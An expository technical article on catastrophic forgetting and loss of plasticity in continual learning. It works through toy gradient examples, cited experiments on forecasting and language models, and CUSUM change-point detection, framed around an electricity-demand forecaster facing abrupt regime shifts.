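# Catastrophic forgetting and adaptation when data change abruptly at unknown times

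## Learning from a stream that changes without notice

Continual learning is the study of machine learning models, called continual learners, that keep training as data arrive and cannot freely revisit everything they have already seen. Suppose a continual learner forecasts a town's electricity demand an hour ahead and updates itself after every reading. A large factory runs for the first 2,000 hours and then closes, which lowers demand at every hour of the day. The factory reopens at hour 3,000. The model receives only the demand readings, with no information about the factory.

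A regime is a stretch of the stream during which the data distribution stays roughly the same. A shift, or change point, is the moment when one regime gives way to another. Here, the factory is running in regime A and closed in regime B, and the forecaster meets A, then B, then A again. It has to adapt quickly when the factory closes, or its forecasts will stay too high. It would also benefit from keeping what it learned about A, because the reopening is a recurrence, the return of a regime it has met before. It could then recall A, which means restoring good forecasts from stored knowledge instead of relearning the pattern. Ordinary neural networks usually adapt to a new regime, but they are strikingly bad at retaining what they learned about earlier ones.

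### What ordinary training assumes

Supervised learning fits a function $f_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, to pairs of an input $x$ and a target $y$. A loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from the target. Gradient descent takes an example, or a small batch, works out in which direction the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a short step the other way:

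$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a great many times.

The rule uses only the examples in the current batch, so their source matters. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) note in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* that most supervised methods assume each example is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Every batch is then a fair sample of everything the model will face, so an update that improves the model on the batch tends to improve it overall. Shuffling the training set makes the assumption roughly true. In the electricity stream, the batches between hours 2,000 and 3,000 are a fair sample of B but contain nothing about A.

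One solution is to store all the data and retrain on all of it. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) write in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners in industry tend to do this periodically, from scratch, despite the computation required. A continual learner, by definition, cannot do this or can do it only sparingly.

### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

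Catastrophic forgetting is a rapid, large loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on new data. Researchers in the 1980s expected some interference but hoped it would be mild. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and his co-authors speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen used simple arithmetic to show that a network can quickly lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly, and then on the 17 "twos" sums. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five trials on the twos. Five trials later they were at 1%,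 and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned information in networks trained on items one after another. This forgetting is called "catastrophic" because it is so much more abrupt than in people, who forget gradually when new material competes with old.

The network forgot because of the order of the data, not because it was too small to hold both sets of sums. When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set of single-digit sums, the same network learned them all. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and found the same forgetting. Of 16 ones problems, it answered an average of 8.6 correctly after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They got similar results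 with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units (the units between input and output).

Hetherington and Seidenberg nevertheless thought the alarm about forgetting was overdone, and their reasons are directly relevant to streams in which old regimes return. After 40 passes through the twos, the network answered 12.5% of the ones correctly. Three passes of retraining on a mixture of ones and new "threes" problems raised that to 86.3%, and over the first 25 passes the network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Psychologists call this head start "savings". The weights still held a good deal of information about the ones even when the network's answers were wrong. In another run, the experimenters gradually replaced old problems with new problems, and the network still answered 91% of the ones correctly 35 passes after it had last trained on them.

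They concluded that strict blocks of training were unrealistic, since children practise old sums alongside new ones. That is a fair point about children, but an abrupt shift does produce such blocks. After the factory closes, no new factory-open readings arrive to refresh the model. A learner also cannot count on savings. French notes that later work found forgetting that was not "shallow" in this way, and describes an experiment in which rats showed no savings. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and made the second switch no faster than the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

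### Writing the stream down

A task is one input-output problem, defined by its own data distribution. Write $D_k$ for the distribution of task $k$. The $n$-th example of the stream then comes from a mixture:

$$(x_n, y_n) \sim \sum_k \pi_k(n)\, D_k, \qquad \sum_k \pi_k(n) = 1$$

The weight $\pi_k(n)$ is the probability that example $n$ belongs to task $k$. This slightly simplifies the notation of van de Ven and colleagues, who let data arrive in chunks and index the examples within each chunk. They call the full set of weights over time the schedule, a term they take from *Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Shanahan, Kaplanis and Mitrović, 2021), among others. The schedule determines how the stream changes over time, within the limits set by the tasks.

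The electricity stream has two tasks and an abrupt schedule. $\pi_A(n)$ equals 1 up to hour 2,000, drops to 0 until hour 3,000, and then returns to 1, with $\pi_B(n) = 1 - \pi_A(n)$ throughout. The return to 1 is the recurrence, so a task can fill several separate stretches of the stream. A learner that looks for the factory's closure in the readings will detect it some hours late, and the detection delay is the number of observations between the closure and its detection. If the learner files factory-closed readings under A during this delay, the result is contamination, which means that data from one regime are stored or averaged as if they came from another.

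For a gradual transition, let $\pi_A(n)$ fall steadily from 1 to 0 over 500 hours. Halfway through, each reading is equally likely to come from A or B. (A factory running at half strength would instead produce readings from a distribution that belongs to neither task.) Shanahan and colleagues use a "Gaussian schedule", in which the probability of seeing each class of image follows a bell curve over time. The curves peak at different times and overlap, so one class gradually replaces another without any boundary.

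In this notation, random training on ones and twos together has the schedule $\pi_{\text{ones}}(n) = \pi_{\text{twos}}(n) = 1/2$ for all $n$. Block training uses the same two tasks and network but a different schedule.

Gradual transitions are not always less harmful than abrupt ones, though they were in the arithmetic experiment. Shanahan and colleagues tested an ensemble of simple classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy over all ten classes reached 79.0% when the classes came two at a time with abrupt switches, and 50.1% under the gradual Gaussian schedule. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 55.3% and 39.0%.

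### What the learner does not know

Researchers often describe a method as "task-agnostic", and the phrase can mean at least four things, which van de Ven and colleagues separate:

- Task identity is hidden at test time: an input arrives for prediction without a label for the task it belongs to.
- Task identity is hidden in training: the training examples carry no such label either.
- Switches come unannounced. This is a separate matter from identity, because a learner could hear a bell at every shift and still not know which task had begun.
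- There are no discrete tasks at all, as when the factory's output drifts continuously and no two weeks share quite the same distribution. The sum in the formula then becomes an integral. van de Ven and colleagues knew of no systematic study of that case when they wrote.

The electricity forecaster is task-agnostic in a strong sense, because it is given neither the identity of the task nor notice of a change. The related term "task-free" describes a stream that provides no task boundaries in training, or a method that needs none. Some writers use it only for gradual transitions, but *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the online version of the setting more broadly. In that definition, the distribution may shift abruptly or gradually, the learner isn't told when or how, it has no task identifiers in training or at test time, and it sees each example once.

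Another widely used classification distinguishes three settings only by what the learner knows and must do at test time. In task-incremental learning, the learner always knows which task it faces, just as someone who learns the piano and then the violin can see which instrument is in front of them. Forgetting is easy to avoid because the learner can keep a separate network for each task, but it is difficult to do better than that by sharing knowledge between tasks. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the circumstances change, as in driving in sun, rain and snow, and the learner may have to answer without knowing which circumstances hold. In class-incremental learning, the learner must distinguish among a growing set of classes. A network that sees pianos and guitars first, and saxophones and violins later, must eventually tell all four apart, including pairs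 such as guitar and violin that never appeared together in training.

In any of these scenarios, switches during training can be announced or unannounced. The electricity stream is domain-incremental, with unannounced switches. Memory alone is not enough for this stream, because A and B require different forecasts at the same hour and temperature. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoid such conflicts by giving the learner a task descriptor with every example. Without one, no function of only hour and temperature can be right in both regimes. The learner needs some evidence about the present regime, and the last few readings are the obvious source.

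### Measuring what is kept and what is learned

Stability is the ability to keep performing well on earlier tasks, and plasticity is the ability to learn new data quickly and well. Improving one tends to weaken the other. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) attribute catastrophic forgetting to this "stability-plasticity dilemma" in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

To put numbers on it, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the learner on every task each time it finishes one. $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, average accuracy and backward transfer are

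$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer is the change in performance on earlier tasks after later training, and for accuracy a negative value means forgetting. Take a classifier that trains on A and then on B, with these invented scores:

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
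| After training on A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| After training on B | 0.35 | 0.93 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.35 + 0.93)/2 = 0.64. Backward transfer is the difference between the two entries for A, 0.35 − 0.95 = −0.60. A rigid classifier that hardly changes after A might end with 0.95 on A and 0.33 on B. Its average accuracy is also 0.64, but its backward transfer is zero. Average accuracy can therefore be the same for a learner that forgets the old task and one that never learns the new one, so it should be reported with a second measure, such as backward transfer.

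Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes over the data, the network reached an average accuracy of 0.89 when they shuffled all the tasks together, but only 0.43 when it learned them in sequence, with a backward transfer of −0.40. With one pass per task, the sequential figures were 0.53 and −0.08. The average accuracy on each task just after training on it, calculated from these figures, was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The extra passes therefore helped the network learn each task better at first but made it forget much more afterward.

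An A, B, A stream needs at least a third row in the table, for the period after A returns. Even then, the score at the end of that period may not show whether the network recalled A at once or relearned it from scratch. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allow for more frequent tests, up to one after every example, which turns each column of the table into a learning curve. These measures require the evaluator to know where the tasks begin and end, and the choice of boundaries can affect the result. For a forecaster whose errors matter every hour, regret is often a more natural measure. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a stated reference that had more information or made better choices, such as a forecaster given the date of the factory's closure in advance.

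### The families of remedies

van de Ven and colleagues sort the proposed remedies into six families, which many methods combine. Replay trains on stored or generated old examples together with new ones. Parameter regularization adds a penalty for changing weights that seem important for earlier tasks. Functional regularization instead penalizes changes in the network's outputs at a chosen set of inputs. Optimization-based methods alter the update step, for instance by adjusting any gradient that would raise the loss on old examples. Context-dependent processing uses different parts of the network for different tasks and, taken to the extreme, gives each regime its own expert (a separate model, adapter or stored context). Template-based classification learns a representation of each class separately and assigns an input to the class whose template fits it best.

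Methods developed on streams with marked task boundaries can depend on those marks, because they update the memory buffer or replace the saved copy of the network at each boundary. The electricity forecaster gets no such mark at hour 2,000.

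## Why networks overwrite old knowledge, and what preventing it costs

Between hours 2,000 and 3,000, the electricity forecaster trains only on factory-closed readings. These updates may damage its forecasts for the factory-open regime, depending on how the gradients of the two regimes align.

### How a step for one task hurts another

Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the average losses on tasks A and B, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for their gradients at the current weights. A small step on B's data changes A's loss by roughly

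$$L_A(\theta - \alpha g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\alpha\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is positive, a step that lowers B's loss also lowers A's. A negative inner product means the step raises A's loss, which is called interference. During regime B, plain gradient descent computes only $g_B$, so it takes the step in both cases.

Two weights are enough to see it happen. Let

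$$L_A = \tfrac12 w_1^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac12 (w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$$

and suppose that training on A has left the weights at (0, 0), where A's loss is zero. B's gradient there is (−2, −2), so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.2, 0.2). A's gradient was zero before this step, but now it is (0.2, 0). B's is (−1.6, −1.6), the inner product is −0.32, and each further step raises A's loss. The weights travel along the diagonal and stop at (1, 1), where B's loss is zero and A's has risen to 0.5.

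This forgetting was avoidable, because the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks. Training on B alone misses them because every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ solves B, and gradient descent ends at the point nearest its start. Training on both tasks together leads to (0, 2), just as McCloskey and Cohen's network learned all its arithmetic when the sums were shuffled. Alternating between the tasks also leads to (0, 2), but more slowly. If the learner trains fully on each task in turn, A's loss at the end of successive B periods is 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 and so on. So recurrence can reduce forgetting without any special method, provided that a joint solution exists.

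A learner that keeps a few examples of A can do better. It can estimate $g_A$ from them and, whenever the inner product is negative, remove the harmful part of the step:

$$\tilde g = g_B - \frac{g_B \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A$$

In the two-weight example, the rule leaves the first step unchanged because $g_A$ is still zero. It then cancels all further movement in $w_1$, and the weights end at (0.2, 1.8), which solves B with a loss of only 0.02 on A.

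### The stability-plasticity trade-off

Now take a single weight $w$, with a target of 0 in task A and 2 in task B. The losses are $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $\tfrac12 (w-2)^2$, and no value of $w$ makes both zero. Suppose the learner has finished A at $w = 0$ and trains on B with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} w^2$ for moving away from the old value. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives $(w - 2) + \lambda w = 0$, so

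$$w = \frac{2}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty λ | Final w | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.64 |

With no penalty, the learner is fully plastic and forgets A, while a very large penalty makes it stable but hardly able to learn B. The combined loss is lowest halfway between the two solutions, where the learner is wrong by 1 in both regimes. This is a poor compromise for a forecaster, since only one regime holds at a time.

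A trade-off can also appear when the tasks do not conflict. In the two-weight example, putting the same penalty, with λ = 1, on both weights makes them settle at (2/3, 2/3), with a loss of about 0.22 on each task, even though (0, 2) still solves both. A penalty on $w_1$ alone would have led to (0, 2). Methods that penalize changes to important weights rely on this. So a trade-off between stability and plasticity in an experiment may come from the tasks or the method.

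*Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the training method is often to blame for forgetting. Its network predicts where a road user will be three seconds later. It learns from 11 datasets of intersections, roundabouts and merging lanes, seeing each case once. The miss rate is the share of predicted endpoints that fall outside a small area around the true position. Backward transfer is the change in miss rate on earlier datasets after training on later ones, so a positive value means forgetting. It averaged 20.32 percentage points with plain training and 5.87 with gradient projection, which used 1,000 stored cases.

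Protecting old knowledge raised the average miss rate on the dataset the network had just learned from 2.3% to 3.2%, calculated over the ten datasets after the first. Most of the increase came early in the sequence. On the third dataset the miss rate rose from 1.68% to 8.82%, while on the fifth it fell from 10.56% to 5.63%. The average distance between the best prediction and the truth hardly changed, rising from 0.76 m to 0.78 m.

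Lin and colleagues then added replay of stored cases whose gradients resembled those of the current data. Average backward transfer was −0.01 points and the miss rate on new datasets fell to 1.5%, both better than with plain training. Replaying randomly chosen cases protected old knowledge about as well but helped less on new datasets. At least on these datasets, much of the apparent trade-off between keeping old knowledge and learning new data was avoidable.

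### When the target depends on something hidden

No method of updating a single weight can rescue the one-weight example. He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, turn this into a general argument about learners that do not know which task they face:

1. The learner predicts from the input $x$ alone, using one set of weights: $\hat y = \hat f(x; \theta)$.
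2. The correct target depends on the input and on a hidden context $c$, such as whether the factory is open: $y = f(x, c)$.
3. At some two times the input is the same, the context differs, and so does the target.
4. With fixed weights, equal inputs give equal predictions, so at least one of these two predictions must be wrong.
5. Therefore no single setting of $\theta$ fits all past data, and a learner that is to handle both regimes has to infer the context.

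The argument is sound and applies to networks of any size. It was a criticism of the task-agnostic methods of the time, which relied on the assumption that some set of weights could fit all the data seen so far.

Inferring the context is necessary here but not sufficient. Suppose the learner knows that $c = 0$ in regime A and $c = 1$ in regime B, and predicts $w_1 + w_2 c$. The losses become $\tfrac12 w_1^2$ and $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, as in the two-weight example. Knowing the context makes the problem solvable, but plain training on B still ends at (1, 1) and forgets A. He and colleagues therefore combine task inference with a continual-learning method that protects the shared weights.

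One test of this argument used images of handwritten digits and shuffled the labels to make five tasks, so an image of a 3 might be labelled 7 in one task and 1 in another. Nothing in the image showed which task it came from. After training on all five tasks in turn, each network took five gradient steps on the same fresh labelled batch from the task being tested. Networks trained with Adam (a standard optimizer) or Bayesian Gradient Descent (a continual-learning method that slows changes to weights it treats as certain) still scored at chance on the earlier tasks. The methods built to infer the task recovered their performance on those tasks.

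The argument depends on its third premise, which often fails. Sometimes the input reveals the task, as in the more common version of this benchmark, which shuffles pixels instead of labels and so gives the images from each shuffle a recognizable look. Sometimes the regimes differ only in which inputs occur. For example, a forecaster may see a run of hot days and then cold ones, while demand depends on temperature in the same way throughout. In either case, one function can be right in every regime.

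The premise also fails if the designer adds the last 24 readings to the electricity forecaster's input. One fixed function can then forecast well in both regimes. It will still forecast poorly for a few hours after each shift, while most of the recent readings come from the old regime.

Forgetting can be total even when the premise fails. He and colleagues also trained networks on ten alphabets in turn, with 20 characters from each. The alphabets look different, and each of the 200 characters had its own output, so the targets never clashed. Bayesian Gradient Descent with this single output layer still scored zero on every alphabet except the last. It did well only when they gave each alphabet its own output layer and told the network which one to use.

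### Similar tasks, different tasks

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar, rather than when they have least in common. Their explanation builds on interference. They trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn and looked for the layers responsible for forgetting. Layers near the input barely changed during the second task. Resetting the layers near the output to their values from before the second task sharply raised accuracy on the first, while resetting the layers near the input did much less.

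That suggests a simplified model in which the features are frozen after the first task and only the final layer learns. The output is $f(x) = \sum_\mu \theta_\mu\, g_\mu(x)$, where the $g_\mu$ are the features, and a training step on the second task changes the output for an old input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\, g_\mu(x')$$

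The sum runs over the new training inputs $x'$, and $\eta$ is the step size. An old prediction therefore gets worse only if the old and new features overlap and the errors on the new data push the output the wrong way. Very different tasks lack this overlap. Nearly identical tasks overlap completely, but their targets agree, so further training is harmless. Tasks of intermediate similarity cause damage because their features overlap enough for new training to change old predictions, and their targets differ enough to make those changes harmful.

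The two-weight example shows the same pattern when the angle $\varphi$ between the two inputs varies. Suppose A's input is (1, 0), B's is $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$, and the ideal weights (0, 2) produce both targets. Starting from (0, 0) and training fully on B leaves A with a loss of $\tfrac12 \sin^2 2\varphi$. This loss is zero at 0°, where the tasks coincide, and at 90°, where their inputs are orthogonal. It peaks at 0.5 at 45°, which is the original example.

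How similar two tasks are to a network depends on what it has learned to distinguish. In one experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues first trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart. It forgot less when the next task involved other objects than when it involved animals. In another experiment, the first task mixed two animals with two objects, and the classes most like the next task were forgotten most. The mixed task had forced the network to represent animals and objects differently, which moved the dissimilar task from the middle of the similarity range to the far end. Adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task also encouraged distinct representations and could reduce forgetting.

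In a theoretical analysis, *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) define each task by a "teacher" network that supplies the targets, so they can set the similarity between tasks exactly. They derive equations for the error of a two-layer "student" that learns from one teacher and then another. Forgetting again peaked at intermediate feature similarity. But tasks can also be similar in how they combine features into an answer, and the two kinds of similarity interact, with different effects on how fast forgetting starts and how far it goes. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023), which analyzes linear models, includes a four-task sequence in which making two of the tasks less alike reduces forgetting.

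So for time series, how alike two curves look may be a poor guide to what a model will forget. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) compared French electricity datasets using dynamic time warping, a standard distance that stretches one series in time to match another. By this measure, national residential demand and a single household's demand were almost identical (0.037), while solar and wind output were much further apart (0.322). The observed forgetting did not follow this ordering. A better guide was the model's error on dataset $j$ after training on dataset $i$, divided by its error on $j$ before that training. For one pair of synthetic datasets this ratio was 1.52, and switching between them raised the error on the old dataset from 0.33 to 2.86.

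### Losing the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn from new data, so after many tasks a network may fail to learn the next one. This failure is separate from forgetting, and either can occur without the other.

To isolate the effect, they built a long sequence of tasks of constant difficulty from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses, and the thousand classes give about half a million possible pairs. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear model or lower, whatever the step size. Networks were scored only on the current task, so forgetting cannot explain the decline.

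A second experiment added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, kept the old classes in training, and compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it had become a handicap, and with all 100 the older network's accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed abruptly every 2 million steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse.

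Performance can also collapse without abrupt shifts. With friction held constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode.

Dohare and colleagues found that the failing networks had growing weights and many nearly inactive units. Penalizing large weights helped in many cases, and on the ImageNet tasks it kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Their own method, continual backpropagation, worked best overall. It also resets a tiny fraction of little-used units to fresh random values at each step. In streams with recurrence, this could erase units that will be needed again, because a unit that matters only when the factory is open might look little-used while the factory is closed. The experiments don't show whether this happens, since they tested new learning and not the retention of absent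 tasks.

Later work has found the same decline in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the word-embedding table, on eight languages in a repeating cycle. Each language lasted 5 billion tokens (word pieces). After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, recorded how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. More pretraining helped at first in most of the models, and then every one of them began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The decline set in after the first cycle for the smallest models and after the seventh for the one with 83 million parameters. A power law described the onset:

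$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token periods before the decline begins. A model with ten times as many parameters goes about 6.7 times as many periods before declining. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 periods, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This extrapolates to a model three times the size of the largest one tested, but it is consistent with an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

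The smaller models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages from the start, though later than when the languages were cycled. It took 475 billion tokens of mixed training, compared with 320 billion of cycling, before the 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese more slowly than at its first test.

Researchers still lack a reliable warning sign. The 12-million-parameter model kept deteriorating after the fifth cycle even though the number of inactive units stopped rising, and weight size did not track the decline consistently either. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that some popular diagnostics can fail completely. One is the rank of the network's internal representation, which is the number of independent directions its features span. The paper constructs a network whose features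 span $n - 2$ of $n$ possible directions, which looks almost ideal, and a task whose targets lie entirely in a missing direction. Gradient descent on this network makes no progress on the task, while a sufficiently wide, randomly initialized network can remove nearly all the loss in one step.

These diagnostics use only inputs, so they cannot show whether the missing directions matter for the next task. Wang and colleagues propose optimization readiness, a measure that combines the strength and reliability of the gradient on the new task's labelled data. In their tests, it ranked networks by future learning more accurately than diagnostics that ignore the labels. But the learner needs some labelled data from the new regime before it can use the measure.

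### Do scale and pretraining cure forgetting?

In the linear theory of *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), making a network larger does not by itself eliminate forgetting. As the number of parameters grows far beyond what the data require, worst-case forgetting shrinks toward a floor set by the similarity of the tasks, which is 0.0625 for one intermediate level of similarity. A larger network has more room for a solution that fits every task, but, as the two-weight example showed, this does not ensure that gradient descent finds one.

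Karaouli and colleagues tested the hope on forecasting. Three of their models, TimesFM 2.0 and two sizes of Chronos, were foundation models already trained on large collections of time series. The fourth, SAMformer, was a specialized model with about 100,000 parameters that they trained from scratch. Each model learned four datasets in turn. One sequence used synthetic mixtures of sine waves, and the other used French residential demand, solar output, one household's demand and wind output. They also repeated the runs with Dark Experience Replay, which stores old inputs along with the model's earlier predictions for them.

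The table gives the final root mean squared error, averaged over all four datasets, with backward transfer in brackets. Because higher error is worse, positive backward transfer again means forgetting.

| Model (parameters) | Synthetic, plain | Synthetic, replay | Energy, plain | Energy, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMformer (100 thousand) | 2.28 (2.04) | 1.29 (0.15) | 1.69 (0.45) | 1.47 (0.02) |
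| Chronos-small (28 million) | 1.28 (0.93) | 0.75 (0.07) | 1.83 (0.52) | 1.44 (−0.04) |
| Chronos-base (120 million) | 1.77 (1.54) | 0.75 (0.01) | 1.66 (0.33) | 1.44 (−0.05) |
| TimesFM 2.0 (500 million) | 1.13 (0.77) | 0.65 (0.08) | 1.65 (0.25) | 1.43 (−0.03) |

Every model forgot under plain training. The largest forgot least on both sequences, but forgetting did not fall steadily with size. The smaller Chronos forgot less than the larger one on the synthetic data and more on the energy data. Replay made far more difference than size. With replay, the specialized model came within 0.04 of the best foundation model on the energy data, at a five-thousandth of the size. Karaouli and colleagues conclude that the resources a large model needs may not be justified when a small one has a good defence against forgetting.

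That conclusion holds for the energy data, but on the synthetic data the small model, SAMformer, had about twice the error of TimesFM when both used replay. Replay also made SAMformer learn new data less well, which its low backward transfer does not show. Its error on the last synthetic dataset, measured just after training on it, was 1.20 without replay and 2.09 with it, while the figures for TimesFM were 0.77 and 0.81. SAMformer seems to have lacked the capacity for all four datasets, since training on them at once gave it an average error of 1.30, against 0.74 for four separate copies trained on one dataset each. A larger model therefore helps when the regimes are very different, because it can retain old knowledge with less harm to new learning.

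The evidence on language models is more mixed. According to an overview of earlier studies in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Luo and colleagues found that forgetting during continual fine-tuning grew with model size, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But Karaouli and colleagues cite the same study and one other as evidence that larger pretrained models often retain more. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count as forgetting, because a larger model usually starts with a higher score, which can then fall further. The overview also includes a study by Haque, which found that some models degraded sharply while others barely changed.

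It is also unclear how much of this loss is real erasure. According to the same overview, Kotha and colleagues found that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it faces but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. If so, this would be a hidden-context failure rather than a loss of knowledge, much like that of the arithmetic network that gave wrong answers but quickly relearned the correct ones.

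When fine-tuning overwrites useful weights, much of the overwriting seems unnecessary. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and found that forgetting depended heavily on how far the changes overlapped with the pretrained weights. Its method undoes some of the changes, chosen partly by their size relative to the original weights. Across eight datasets, this limited forgetting to 0.25% while maintaining 99.67% accuracy on the new tasks. The method needs no old data, but it does need a copy of the weights from before the new training. If the data stream doesn't mark when changes occur, the learner has to determine when to save that copy.

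## Detecting that the data have shifted

The electricity forecaster has to detect the factory's closure from noisy readings in order to save a copy of its weights at the right time. One low reading could come from a closed factory or a quiet hour. If a detector raises an alarm at every low reading, most of its alarms will be false, but if it waits for near-certainty, the model will train on regime B for days before the alarm.

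The average detection delay and the false-alarm interval describe how well a detector performs. The false-alarm interval is the expected number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden was the first to pose the trade-off between the two as a minimax problem, in 1971. The aim is to find the detector with the smallest worst-case expected delay among all those with a false-alarm interval of at least γ.

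### CUSUM

E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), published in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence until they amount to a convincing case. Let $y_n$ be the forecast error at hour $n$ divided by its usual standard deviation, with demand below the forecast counted as positive. The score starts at zero and follows

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + y_n - k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

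Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a plain running total is unsuitable because it drifts further and further from zero even when nothing changes. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every step pulls the score down, so only a persistent shift can push it up. The reset at zero discards old evidence that nothing had changed, which would otherwise delay the alarm. The best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ for a shift of one standard deviation.

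A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, applies the recursion to 15 simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5. Their mean rises from 50 to about 56.6 at the eighth reading, a jump of 1.3 standard deviations. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the upward score runs as follows:

| Reading | $y_n$ | $y_n - 0.5$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.498 | −0.002 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 1.952 | 1.452 | 1.593 |
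| 9 | 1.892 | 1.392 | 2.985 |
| 10 | 1.860 | 1.360 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 1.136 | 0.636 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 1.431 | 0.931 | 5.913 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the mean changed. None of those five readings stood out by itself, since all were within two standard deviations of the old mean.

If the mean jumps by exactly one standard deviation, the score climbs by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading, so it should take about ten readings to reach 5. The table in SAS's *XCHART Statement* documentation gives a delay of 10.38 readings and a false-alarm interval of 930.89. Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas quotes, comes close to both:

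$$\text{average readings to alarm} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the formula gives a false-alarm interval of 938. For a jump of size 1, replacing $k$ with $k - 1 = -0.5$ gives a detection delay of 10.3.

For the electricity forecaster, this means one false alarm every 39 days or so. A second score that watches for rises in demand halves the interval to 465 hours and leaves the delay at 10.38. Raising the threshold is cheap:

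| Threshold | False-alarm interval (one-sided) | Delay for a jump of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.38 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.37 |

Each extra unit adds two hours of delay but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer.

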